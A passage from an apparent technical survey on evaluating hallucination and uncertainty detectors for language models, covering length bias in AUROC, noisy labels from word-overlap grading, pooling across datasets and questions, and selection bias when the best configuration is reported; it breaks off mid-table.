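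In practice the bias can go either way. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation between perplexity and answer length of 0.84 for a Llama model and −0.42 for a Mistral model. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) also reports a clear length bias in scores that are supposed to be adjusted for length. It fits a straight line that predicts the score from the length, then uses the residual as the new score. This needs no labels, but it removes only the linear part of the relationship, and it discards useful information if wrong answers really are longer.

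### Token-level and answer-level AUROC

Some papers compute AUROC over tokens instead of answers, which gives the probability that a random wrong token outscores a random correct one. This token-level AUROC can't be compared with an answer-level one, as the length formula shows.

Suppose a detector gives correct tokens random scores and gives each wrong token a score distributed like the highest of nine correct ones. A wrong token then outscores a correct one with probability 9/10, so the token-level AUROC is 0.90. If a 100-token answer contains one wrong token, its highest score is distributed like the highest of 99 + 9 = 108 random scores. In a 100-token answer with no wrong tokens, it is the highest of 100. The answer-level AUROC with the maximum rule is therefore 108/208, or about 0.52.

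Averaging can also turn a weak token-level detector into a strong answer-level one. Suppose tokens in wrong answers score slightly higher on average than tokens in correct answers, giving a token-level AUROC of only 0.55. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, averaging over 100 tokens raises the answer-level AUROC to 0.90. Real scores are correlated, so the gain would be smaller.

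Snel and Oh's 0.8 for first tokens and the AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90 for TokenHD-8B in the previous section are token-level figures. They don't measure how well the same scores would separate answers that contain errors from those that don't.

### How much length predicts on its own

Janiak and colleagues tested detectors on three sets of factual questions, with answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They also tried three detectors that use nothing but length. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled the answers by comparing them with the references. These are the average AUROCs when the prompt included five example answers:

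| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of ten sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of those ten lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

EigenScore measures how much the model's activations vary across the ten samples, and its correlation with length was above 0.8 on both models. On Mistral, the mean length of the samples beat both EigenScore and perplexity. The paper's claim that simple length heuristics can match or exceed semantic entropy holds on some individual datasets, but semantic entropy was ahead on average for both models.

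Part of this signal is real, since models can ramble when they don't know the answer. Janiak and colleagues also counted refusals as hallucinations. A refusal may be longer than a one-word answer, so counting refusals this way could have raised the figures.

The length gap also depends on the prompt. When the researchers asked for concise answers, the median length was 16 tokens for correct answers and 46 for wrong ones. If the token scores were random noise, a wrong answer of 46 tokens would have a higher maximum score than a correct answer of 16 tokens 74% of the time. When they asked for long answers, the medians were 196 and 197, so length was useless for telling them apart. A detector that relies on length could therefore do well in an evaluation and fail after someone edits the prompt.

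### When the labels depend on length too

Many evaluations label answers by their word overlap with the reference, usually measured with ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, then uses F1 to combine the fraction of the answer's words and the fraction of the reference's words that the sequence covers. Janiak and colleagues followed earlier work in labeling an answer wrong if its score was below 0.3.

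Marking answers by word-overlap F1 penalises complete sentences. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", the two share one word, out of six in the answer and one in the reference. F1 is 2/7, or 0.29, so the answer counts as wrong. With the stricter threshold of 0.5, which is also common, even a correct four-word answer fails against a one-word reference.

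When the language model's verdicts replaced these labels, the AUROC of perplexity for Mistral on one dataset fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper's headline figure for this drop is 45.9%, which is relative to the lower value; the drop is 31% of the original value. The detector lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5. This was the worst case, and for Llama the average AUROC of perplexity rose slightly, from 0.715 to 0.725. These figures come from prompts without examples. With five example answers in the prompt, the AUROC gap between the two kinds of label shrank for most detectors, probably because the model then copied the short format of the references.

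The language model's judgments also matched people's more often. Three annotators checked 200 of Mistral's answers. When the language model marked an answer wrong, they agreed 74% of the time, compared with only 40% for ROUGE. The researchers chose the sample to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both would probably do better on ordinary data.

Janiak and colleagues also found that repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, without adding content, could raise AUROC. With ROUGE labels, it rose on one dataset from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four.

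*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from a larger comparison of eight kinds of detector, seven ways of labelling answers, four models and four datasets. Answer length was a competitive detector when labels were based on word overlap or on similarity between text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning), but it came last when language models did the labelling. On 450 answers that human annotators checked, the language-model graders agreed with the annotators most closely.

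Both papers find that overlap labels exaggerate how well length predicts errors. They differ on how predictive length is when the labels are good, since it still reached an AUROC of about 0.67 to 0.69 in Janiak and colleagues' data.

### Which label errors change the ranking

Santilli and colleagues also worked out what label errors do to AUROC. Let A be the true AUROC, a the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. Assume the label errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores. A random pair of one "wrong" and one "correct" answer then falls into one of three cases:

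- Both labels are right, with probability ab, and the detector wins the pair with probability A.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The pair is really the other way round, so the detector wins with probability 1 − A.
- One label is wrong, so both answers are really of the same kind, and the detector wins half the time.

Adding these up gives

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(a + b − 1)

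With a = 0.95 and b = 0.85, the last factor is 0.8. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 then measures 0.74, and one with 0.70 measures 0.66. Both values move towards 0.5, but the better detector still scores higher as long as a + b is greater than 1. The paper's formula shrinks every detector's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, so the estimate is biased, although the main text calls it noisy but unbiased.

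The ranking can still change by chance, because the gap between the detectors has shrunk but the noise hasn't. Measured AUROC can also drop sharply when few answers are wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a grader catches all ten but also marks 1% of the correct answers as wrong. About half of the answers marked wrong are then actually correct, so b is 0.5, and a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.70.

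The argument fails when label errors and detector scores both depend on length. Suppose 100 wrong and 100 correct answers have the same spread of lengths, so that length has a true AUROC of 0.5. A grader marks the longest 20 correct answers as wrong and makes no other mistakes. Length ranks all 20 mislabelled answers above the 80 remaining correct ones, and it ranks the truly wrong answer higher in 60% of the pairs that match a truly wrong answer with a remaining correct one. Its measured AUROC is therefore (100 × 0.6 + 20 × 1)/120 = 0.67. A detector that ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.65 gets a measured AUROC of only (100 × 0.65 + 20 × 0.5)/120 = 0.63, so it ranks below length even though length does not predict errors.

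Length is the most obvious shared cause, but there are others. Santilli and colleagues point out that rare words could both raise a detector's score and reduce the answer's overlap with the reference. They also warn against using the same language model as grader and detector, because it may make the same mistakes in both roles. A probe trained on biased labels can also learn the bias directly.

### Studies that compare aggregation rules

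Length-dependent labels make some comparisons of aggregation rules hard to interpret. Qiao and colleagues tested theirs on four question sets with ROUGE-L labels at the 0.5 threshold, and on RAGTruth with human labels. These AUROCs, in percent, are for Llama-2-7B on the question sets and for all 899 answers on RAGTruth:

| Rule | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD | CoQA | RAGTruth (human labels) |
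|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (perplexity) | 73.6 | 81.6 | 47.6 | 37.4 | 47.3 |
| Maximum (minimum probability) | 75.4 | 81.1 | 77.4 | 76.1 | 42.8 |
| Lowest word pair | 73.9 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 58.7 |

The rules are nearly tied on the first two datasets, but on SQuAD and CoQA the word-pair rule leads the mean by 37 and 47 points. An advantage that large on only some datasets is suspicious. It probably arises because the model often answers these questions in full sentences. The labels then mark many correct sentences as wrong, while the extra words lower the mean and the extra word pairs raise the word-pair score. The paper's second set of labels, based on text embeddings, shows the same pattern, but Santilli and colleagues found that this kind of label is also unreliable. The word-pair rule still leads on the human labels, although at 0.587 it is not a strong detector. RAGTruth also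 mixes three tasks, which can distort an AUROC.

The type of average used in the word-pair rule matters for long answers. Replacing the ordinary average of the two words' probabilities with a geometric or harmonic one hardly changed the results on the question sets, but it lowered AUROC on RAGTruth from 0.587 to below 0.39. With those averages, one very unlikely word is enough to produce an extreme score, and a long answer is more likely to contain such a word.

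Fujikawa and Sato's comparison of the mean and the maximum is better controlled. The two detectors had the same structure and the same tuning budget, and a language model labelled the answers. The maximum won all twelve comparisons, and its average lead over the four question sets was 0.015 to 0.021, depending on the model. These answers were short, with average lengths of 6 to 35 tokens. The researchers also tested answers with a median of about 740 tokens, which they called hallucinated if at least 10% of the names and other entities they had checked were unsupported:

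| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.623 | 0.633 |
| HaMI (top 10% of token scores) | 0.711 | 0.665 |
| Mean of features | 0.759 | 0.739 |
| Maximum of features | 0.783 | 0.739 |

Using many tokens helped much more than the choice between mean and maximum. Length alone had an AUROC of at most 0.59 here, so it can't explain the results. The tie on the larger model makes sense given the labels. An answer counts as hallucinated only if a certain share of its entities are unsupported, so its errors are spread out, which favors the mean.

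Averaging has another advantage, which appears when the data change. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained the same kind of probe on different choices of tokens and tested it on familiar data and on a task it had not seen in training. They used the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as the most doubtful ones are removed. A perfect detector scores 1 and random scores give 0, so the numbers are not AUROCs. They are averages over two models and three datasets:

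| Activations used | Familiar data | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the answer | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Last token of the answer | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Random token of the answer | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Last token before the answer | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Average over prompt and answer | 0.33 | 0.06 |

The average and the last token showed no real difference on familiar data, but on a new task the last token did worse than a token picked at random. The comparison didn't include the maximum, which Fujikawa and Sato prefer, so it doesn't show whether that rule is equally robust.

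Stacey and colleagues also report results for the plain sum of token scores, here the probability of the whole answer. On short answers it scored 0.57 for Llama and 0.64 for Gemma, and almost no trained detector beat it on new data. On long answers it scored −0.01 and −0.10, no better than chance, as one would expect if the number of tokens dominates the sum.

More elaborate rules have a mixed record. *LoRU* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ranks each token's uncertainty against the 20 tokens before it and uses the ranks to select or weight parts of a long chain of reasoning. It reports a higher AUROC in 76.9% of 65 settings. But its results table shows that a setting counts as an improvement if any of two or three new rules beats the original. If all the rules were equally good, a new one would still come first by chance in about 70% of settings. Individual rules can also sharply lower AUROC.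 For Qwen3.5-4B on one small set of problems, keeping only the top-ranked span lowered it from 0.87 to 0.36.

### Checks for length effects

The easiest check is to compute the AUROC of the token count and report it next to the other results. This takes one line of code and no model access. If a detector doesn't clearly beat this baseline, its AUROC is not evidence that it detects anything besides length. If the baseline is well below 0.5, wrong answers tend to be shorter, and the evaluator should negate the token count before comparing.

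A detector can beat the baseline and still get much of its AUROC from length, so the next step is to compare answers of similar length. The evaluator sorts the answers into length bands, computes AUROC within each band, and averages the results, weighting each band by its number of wrong–correct pairs. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.75 overall but 0.56 within bands, most of its advantage over chance comes from differences in answer length.

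The bands have to be narrow. In a band from 100 to 200 tokens, taking the maximum of pure-noise token scores can still give an AUROC of up to 0.67. If the longest answer in a band is at most 25% longer than the shortest, the limit is 0.56. Narrow bands contain few wrong answers, so each band's AUROC will be noisy, and the weighted average across bands is the one to report. The overall AUROC should still be reported with it, because length may be a real clue that the operator is happy to use.

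Neither check can correct bad labels, so people have to re-grade a sample that includes both long and short answers. If the automatic grader makes more mistakes on long answers, detectors whose scores rise with length will look better than they are, even if the grader's overall accuracy is high.

A comparison of detectors should use one aggregation rule for all of them, chosen before anyone looks at the test results. If a paper takes the maximum for its own token scores and the mean for the baseline, the difference in results may come entirely from the rule. If no single rule suits every detector, researchers can report each detector under each rule, so that readers can compare detectors under the same rule.

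## Combining results from several datasets, questions or models

The previous section suggests comparing answers only within length bands. The same precaution applies more generally, because evaluations often mix datasets, tasks, questions or models whose error rates differ. A detector can then raise its pooled AUROC, which is computed on all the answers together, by recognising which group an answer came from. Within-group AUROC uses only pairs of answers from the same group. The two values can differ widely, and either can be higher.

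### Which pairs a pooled AUROC compares

Suppose dataset A has 100 wrong and 900 correct answers, and dataset B has 600 wrong and 400 correct. A detector that can't judge correctness at all gives every answer from B a score of 1 and every answer from A a score of 0. Pooling the datasets makes 700 × 1,300 = 910,000 pairs of a wrong and a correct answer:

| Wrong answer from | Correct answer from | Pairs | AUROC on these pairs | Pairs won |
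|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 90,000 | 0.5 | 45,000 |
| B | B | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| B | A | 540,000 | 1 | 540,000 |
| A | B | 40,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All | All | 910,000 | 0.775 | 705,000 |

The detector performs at chance within each dataset, yet its pooled AUROC is 705,000/910,000 = 0.775. This is about the same as the probe's AUROC in the OpenHalDet table.

The same sum works for any number of groups. Let group g have w_g wrong answers and group h have c_h correct ones, and let A_gh be the probability that a random wrong answer from g outscores a random correct one from h. With W wrong and C correct answers in total,

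pooled AUROC = Σ (w_g × c_h × A_gh) / (W × C)

where the sum runs over all pairs of groups, including each group paired with itself. Keeping only the terms with g = h, and dividing by the number of pairs they contain, gives the within-group AUROC.

In the example, both answers come from the same dataset in only 36% of the pairs. With k groups of the same size and error rate, the share of pairs within a group is 1/k. If a model answers 1,000 questions ten times each and gets half the answers to every question wrong, only 0.1% of the pairs compare two answers to the same question.

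The weights also depend on how many answers the evaluator collected. If B had only 60 wrong and 40 correct answers, its error rate would still be 60%, but the same detector's pooled AUROC would fall from 0.775 to 0.67.

### A rule that reads only the task

RAGTruth, the collection with human-marked hallucinations, contains three tasks: answering questions, summarising news and describing a business from structured data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed published results on RAGTruth, focusing on ReDeEP, a detector that weighs a model's use of the supplied documents against its use of stored knowledge.

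For Llama-2-7B, the precision and recall figures in the paper imply a test set of 150 answers per task. Hallucinations occur in 123 of the business descriptions, 52 of the answers to questions and 51 of the summaries. These counts are enough to split ReDeEP's overall AUROC into its parts:

| Pairs compared | Share of all pairs | ReDeEP's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Both business descriptions | 7% | 0.395 |
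| Both answers to questions | 10% | 0.636 |
| Both summaries | 10% | 0.577 |
| From different tasks | 73% | 0.80 |
| All | 100% | 0.732 |

The overall AUROC of 0.80 follows from the other figures. The average within-task AUROC, weighted by pairs, is only 0.55. The AUROC of 0.395 is based on 27 correct descriptions and has a standard error of about 0.06, so it may reflect chance rather than a real reversal. But the overall AUROC is higher than the AUROC for any single task, as it is for the two other Llama models in the paper.

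Dubanowska and colleagues then tested a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. Its AUROC was 0.712, ahead of the 0.704 reported for the probe SAPLMA and 0.02 behind ReDeEP, a gap of about one standard error for a single AUROC with this many answers. A probe can easily learn the same rule, because a logistic regression on Llama-2-7B's activations recognised the business prompts perfectly. The team's own logistic probe for hallucinations had an AUROC of 0.795 overall and 0.64 to 0.69 on the separate tasks, so it does better than chance within each task, but not as well as the overall figure suggests.

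The fault lies in the pooling, since the paper that introduced RAGTruth reports its results per task.

### Real signals that pooling hides

Pooling can also make a good detector look useless. In the two-dataset example, suppose a detector ranks the answers within each dataset perfectly but gives every answer from A a higher score than every answer from B. It orders correctly all 330,000 pairs within the datasets and the 40,000 pairs of a wrong answer from A with a correct one from B. It gets the other 540,000 wrong, so its pooled AUROC is 370,000/910,000 = 0.41.

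Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* They wrote right and wrong answers to questions in arithmetic, history and counting, then computed statistics of a model's activations, such as how diffuse they are. These statistics separated right from wrong answers within a subject, but their typical values differed so much between subjects that detection got worse when all the subjects were pooled.

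One remedy is to compare each answer with altered copies of itself. For "4 × 3 is 12", this means also scoring "13", "9" and "15", and using their average score to normalise the original's. This raised pooled AUROC by more than 34 points over the best unnormalised statistic. The normalisation also improved separation within subjects, which may account for some of the gain. The method suits answers that can be altered mechanically, such as numbers and dates.

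A signal can also change direction between groups. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.8 on one model's answers and 0.2 on another's. If the two groups have the same size, error rate and range of scores, the pooled AUROC can be exactly 0.5. Reversing the scores for the second model would raise its AUROC to 0.8.

*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports a hallucination score that worked in opposite directions for different models. The method links an answer's sentences to the retrieved passages that resemble them and scores the answer by how well its sentences are connected. Correct answers were expected to score higher than hallucinated ones. On average they did for Llama-2, but they scored lower for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B. The pooled AUROC was 0.556, and reversing the scores for GPT and Mistral raised it to 0.669. The paper concludes that pooling had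 been cancelling out opposite signals.

The paper's figures contradict this explanation. AUROC was 0.524 on the Llama answers and 0.509 on the GPT and Mistral answers. Reversing the scores of the GPT and Mistral answers lowers their AUROC to 0.491, which makes ranking within the families slightly worse, so the whole improvement must come from pairs of answers from different families. Llama-2 has the higher error rate, and reversing one family's scores also shifts them relative to the other's. A rule that flags every Llama answer would have an AUROC of about 0.64, if the error rates in the test set match those in the full data.

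The evidence for opposite directions is also weak. Five of the six models have AUROCs between 0.456 and 0.536. The sixth, GPT-3.5, has an AUROC of 0.244, but this is based on only about 11 wrong answers.

### Several answers to the same question

When a model answers several times per question, the answers to each question form a group. Some questions are much harder than others, so a detector can reach a high pooled AUROC by recognising hard questions, even if it cannot distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

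Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, report both figures. They sampled ten answers per question and kept all ten on the same side of the split between training and test data. All three detectors in the table are trained on the model's activations, and LOTUS is the paper's own. The AUROCs are in percent:

| Detector | TruthfulQA, pooled | TruthfulQA, within question | TyDiQA-GP, pooled | TyDiQA-GP, within question |
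|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP, Qwen2.5-7B | 77.5 | 67.8 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| ACT-ViT, Qwen2.5-7B | 85.4 | 78.5 | 82.8 | 81.9 |
| LOTUS, Qwen2.5-7B | 87.8 | 82.1 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| HARP, Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6 | 67.8 | 75.0 | 75.9 |
| ACT-ViT, Llama-3.1-8B | 89.1 | 83.5 | 79.4 | 80.5 |
| LOTUS, Llama-3.1-8B | 89.2 | 82.7 | 82.5 | 81.3 |

On TruthfulQA, every detector's AUROC is 5 to 12 points lower when computed within questions than when pooled across them, and HARP's drops the most. On TyDiQA-GP, the two scores hardly differ. Because the gap depends on the dataset, no fixed adjustment can correct a pooled score.

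Within-question AUROC leaves out questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. It also gives the most weight to evenly split questions, because a question with five correct and five wrong answers supplies 25 pairs, while one with one correct and nine wrong supplies nine. The results are noisy because few pairs remain, roughly 2,000 per run on TruthfulQA. HARP's 67.8 on Llama, for example, has a standard deviation of 8 points over five runs.

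Semantic entropy and similar methods give each question a single score, so all answers to it tie. The within-question AUROC is then exactly 50%, however well the method predicts which questions the model will get wrong. Such a method can't choose the best of ten answers to a question, but it may still be a good way to decide which questions need human review.

### The case against pooling for omnimodal models

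Omnimodal models take audio, images, video and text as input. In *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026) tested confidence scores for two of these models on a benchmark with four parts. Accuracy ranged from about 40% on open-ended questions to over 80% on visual ones. They argue that most pairs in the pooled data compare answers from different parts, and that a score can rank these pairs correctly just by being higher on the easier parts. They relate this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. They therefore report the plain mean of the four AUROCs as their headline figure.

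Three of their scores for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's answers show what changes:

| Score | Audio | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Visual | Mean | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 0.451 | 0.563 | 0.633 | 0.723 | 0.593 | 0.599 |
| Grounding | 0.482 | 0.558 | 0.671 | 0.731 | 0.610 | 0.612 |
| Semantic Volume | 0.667 | 0.542 | 0.592 | 0.606 | 0.602 | 0.637 |

Self-consistency is the share of six sampled answers that agree with the most common one. Grounding weights each answer's vote by how closely its reasoning matches the audio, images and video. Semantic Volume measures how much the sampled answers vary in meaning.

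Semantic Volume has the highest pooled AUROC of the methods tested, but grounding is ahead by only 0.008 in mean AUROC, too little to call it the better method. For the other model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, asking the model how likely its answer was to be right gave a pooled AUROC of 0.698 and a mean of 0.656. Ghinassi and colleagues attribute the drop to the model being more confident on the parts where it does better.

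The mean can also hide differences between types of input. Grounding and Semantic Volume have nearly equal means, but grounding is slightly worse than chance on audio and much better than Semantic Volume on visual questions. Someone building a voice assistant should therefore choose differently from someone building an image search tool, but they couldn't see this from the mean or the pooled figure.

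Self-consistency also ranks Gemini's audio answers in the wrong direction, although it reaches an AUROC of 0.724 on MiniCPM's. A simple calibration model fitted to 200 labelled audio questions revealed this. A small labelled sample is therefore enough to check a detector's direction, but each model and type of input needs its own check.

Within-group AUROC can also measure what one detector adds to another. Ghinassi and colleagues grouped questions by self-consistency score and compared only questions within the same group. On visual questions answered by Gemini, this lowered the grounding detector's AUROC from 0.732 to 0.575, so most of its apparent ability to detect errors overlapped with self-consistency. On audio questions, Semantic Volume still had a within-group AUROC of 0.756.

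### Splitting the wrong answers by type

An evaluator can also sort only the wrong answers into types and compare each type with all the correct answers. Each pair of a wrong and a correct answer then belongs to exactly one type, so the overall AUROC is the average of the types' AUROCs, weighted by each type's share of the errors.

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) reports separate AUROCs for two kinds of error, using detectors that measure disagreement between samples. It asks the model each question three times and counts the question as an error if no answer is right. An error is a "Ghost" if the model mostly repeats the same wrong answer and "Flickering" if its wrong answers vary. For the model LLaDA on TriviaQA, 77.4% of errors were Ghosts, which the detector found about as well as chance (AUROC 0.506). It was excellent at finding the other 22.6% (AUROC 0.963).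 The overall AUROC is 0.774 × 0.506 + 0.226 × 0.963 = 0.61, which makes the detector look weak on errors in general.

The mix of errors can dominate a comparison between models. For the model Dream on the same dataset, the AUROC was 0.511 for Ghosts and 0.881 for other errors. Taken together, these two scores are no better than LLaDA's. But only 30.3% of Dream's errors were Ghosts, so its overall AUROC works out at 0.77. With LLaDA's mix of errors, it would be 0.59.

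The gap between the types is partly circular, because the researchers used agreement between samples both to define the types and to score the answers. They then kept the types fixed and switched to scores based on the wording or meaning of the full responses. The gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29 but stayed positive in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. These scores still measure variation between samples, so they are not fully independent of the types. In a stricter test, a detector that used only how LLaDA built up a single answer also performed worse on Ghosts, by 0.09 to 0.12.

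### When ranking between groups is part of the job

Some detectors have to rank answers from different groups. If a company sends its most doubtful answers to one review team, and its business descriptions are wrong far more often than its summaries, the team should get more of the descriptions. Pooled AUROC is the relevant figure here if the test data have the same mix as the company's traffic. If they don't, the evaluator can put the expected numbers of wrong and correct answers into the formula above. The A_gh values stay the same as long as each group still contains the same kind of answers.

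A detector should still beat a simple baseline that scores every answer by its group's past error rate. This baseline takes little effort to set up, because the operator usually knows which product or task an answer belongs to. In the example with datasets A and B, it has an AUROC of 0.775. If a detector also ranked answers within each dataset with an AUROC of 0.7, the pooled AUROC would rise only to 0.85. A modest gain over the baseline can therefore reflect considerable skill within groups.

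Ranking examples across groups has no value when every decision is made within one group, as when a system picks the best of several answers to one question or a company uses the detector on a single task.

### When right and wrong answers come from different sources

In some benchmarks, the wrong answers were written differently from the correct ones. Grouping answers by how they were written then puts all the correct answers in one group and all the wrong ones in another, so no group contains both kinds to compare. A detector could reach a high AUROC by recognising the style of the wrong answers, and reweighting the results would not reveal this.

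*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) looked for this problem with 22 detection methods, 12 models and six datasets. In four of the datasets, the model reads prepared answers instead of writing its own, and the prompt contains both a correct answer and a wrong one. The control was a score, TxtEmb, that measures the word overlap between the wrong answer and the reference and uses no information from the model. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. The paper treats a detector's result as suspect unless it beats the control by at least 0.05.

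Their most direct evidence comes from DRIFT, their own probe, which uses the changes in activations between layers. Its AUROC was 0.96 on HaluEval's prepared answers but fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the same questions. The benchmark's design may account for only part of this drop, since a model's own mistakes could also be harder to detect than planted ones.

TxtEmb is a weaker control than it looks because it uses the reference answer, which a detector wouldn't normally have. Hussain and Kantarcioglu can reply that the reference is in the prompt in these four datasets. Even so, a high TxtEmb score doesn't prove that a particular probe exploits the difference in wording, and SAPLMA reached only 0.54 on HaluEval. A closer test would train a text classifier on the answers alone, using the same training and test questions as the probe.

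The paper is also inconsistent about the two datasets it treats as clean. One figure shows TxtEmb near 0.50 on HaluBench, but the main results table lists 0.77, which would make HaluBench as suspect as the medical questions. On RAGTruth, the text reports every method between 0.43 and 0.57, but the table lists one at 0.78. RAGTruth's answers also come from six older models, none of which is among the 12 tested, so the probes read a model's activations as it processes text written by another model. This may be one reason they did so badly.

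### Reporting pooled and averaged results together

The plain mean of per-dataset AUROCs avoids comparing answers from different datasets, but it gives a dataset with 30 answers the same weight as one with 3,000. If three AUROCs have standard errors of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.10, their mean has a standard error of 0.035, almost all of it from the third dataset. The within-group AUROC weights datasets by their number of pairs, which reduces this noise but means a large dataset can determine the result. For ReDeEP on RAGTruth, the plain mean over the tasks is 0.54, close to the pair-weighted 0.55 and far from the pooled 0.73.

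Some combinations of model and dataset have no AUROC, as in HalluScan, so a mean can also leave out datasets without the reader knowing. Models' means aren't comparable if they cover different datasets.

A useful report gives the AUROC for each dataset with its numbers of wrong and correct answers, the unweighted mean of these AUROCs, and the pooled AUROC. It also gives the AUROC from scoring each answer only by its group's error rate, so readers can see how much of the pooled AUROC is explained by differences between groups. These error rates should come from training data, like any other fitted score.

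All of these figures need confidence intervals, which the paired bootstrap described earlier can provide. It should resample whole questions within each dataset and treat a question drawn twice as two separate questions. Each round gives the AUROC on each dataset, the mean of these AUROCs, the pooled AUROC and the differences between detectors. The interval for each figure is the middle 95% of its values across rounds.

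Repeating an experiment with new random seeds but the same questions doesn't show how much the result would change with new questions. Across 100 such reruns by Ghinassi and colleagues, the pooled AUROC of self-consistency on Gemini had a standard deviation of 0.005. Their bootstrap over questions gave a 95% interval of 0.576 to 0.618, equivalent to a standard error of about 0.011.

The bootstrap over questions treats the datasets as fixed, so it doesn't indicate how a detector would do on a fifth dataset. No interval could, because there are only four datasets to resample. The spread of the individual AUROCs is a better guide to performance on a new dataset.

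Ghinassi and colleagues keep pooled data for their paired comparisons, arguing that differences in difficulty affect both methods and largely cancel. That is reasonable for two scores built on the same votes, such as grounding and self-consistency. It fails for scores that rank the groups differently, as Semantic Volume's vanishing lead over grounding shows, so the difference between the plain means should also have an interval.

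## Why the best of many configurations looks better than it is

Suppose an evaluator trains one probe on each of a model's 32 layers, and all 32 probes have a true AUROC of 0.70. The test set has 50 wrong and 150 correct answers, so each measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.045. Some probes will score 0.66 and others 0.74 by chance. If the evaluator reports only the highest score, readers may see 0.75 or more, although no probe is that good.

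Every measured AUROC is the sum of a true value and noise. Picking the highest score favours configurations with high true values, but it also favours those whose noise happened to raise their scores, and that luck doesn't carry over to new answers. The amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true value because of this luck is called selection bias, or the winner's curse.

The selected configuration's score is biased only on the data used to choose it, so reporting the best layer's test score is misleading if the layer was chosen on the test set.

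### How the bias depends on the search and the data

If K equally good configurations have scores with the same standard error s and independent, normally distributed noise, the highest score exceeds the true value by s × m(K) on average. Here m(K) is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 2.07 for 32 configurations.

Probes tested on the same answers have correlated noise, like any two detectors that share a test set. If any two configurations' noise has correlation r, we can split each one's noise into a part that all of them share, with variance rs², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − r)s². The shared part moves every score equally, so it doesn't affect which configuration wins, and over repeated tests it averages out to zero. That leaves

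expected excess = s × √(1 − r) × m(K)

With the standard error of 0.045 from the example, the formula gives these values:

| Configurations | m(K) | Independent noise | r = 0.9 | r = 0.9, ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.025 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.064 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.093 | 0.029 | 0.009 |
| 128 | 2.59 | 0.117 | 0.037 | 0.012 |

Going from 32 configurations to 128 increases the bias by only a quarter, while using ten times as much data removes about two thirds of it. The correlation between the layers' AUROCs matters as much as the amount of data. An evaluator can estimate this correlation by computing every layer's AUROC on the same bootstrap resamples. Neighbouring layers will usually be more strongly correlated than distant ones, so using a single value of r is a simplification.

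A sweep can also make useless probes look significant. A single useless probe has a 5% chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5% level. Among 32 independent useless probes, the chance that at least one passes is 81%.

The standard account of the problem is *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010). Cawley and Talbot argue that when researchers choose between models using a criterion such as a cross-validated score, the criterion's low variance is at least as important as the lack of bias that people often praise. This is because a search can fit noise in the criterion just as training can fit noise in the data. They found that the effect can be as large as the differences between learning algorithms. The title names two consequences, a poor choice of model and a biased estimate of its performance, which need separate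 treatment because each can occur without the other.

### Measuring the bias directly

In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) measured both consequences using accuracy rather than AUROC. They ran the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in eight configurations, which differed in sampling temperature, whether the prompt included examples and whether the model reasoned step by step. They treated each configuration's accuracy on the whole question set as its true value. They then drew a small set of questions 20,000 times, each time picking the configuration that scored highest on it.

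In one design, all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, while in the other, each answered its own set of eight, also 64 in total. The table gives the selection bias and the regret in percentage points. Regret is how far the winner's true accuracy falls below that of the best configuration.

| Benchmark | Bias, shared questions | Regret, shared | Bias, separate questions | Regret, separate |
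|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.5 | 0.4 | 21.4 | 2.5 |
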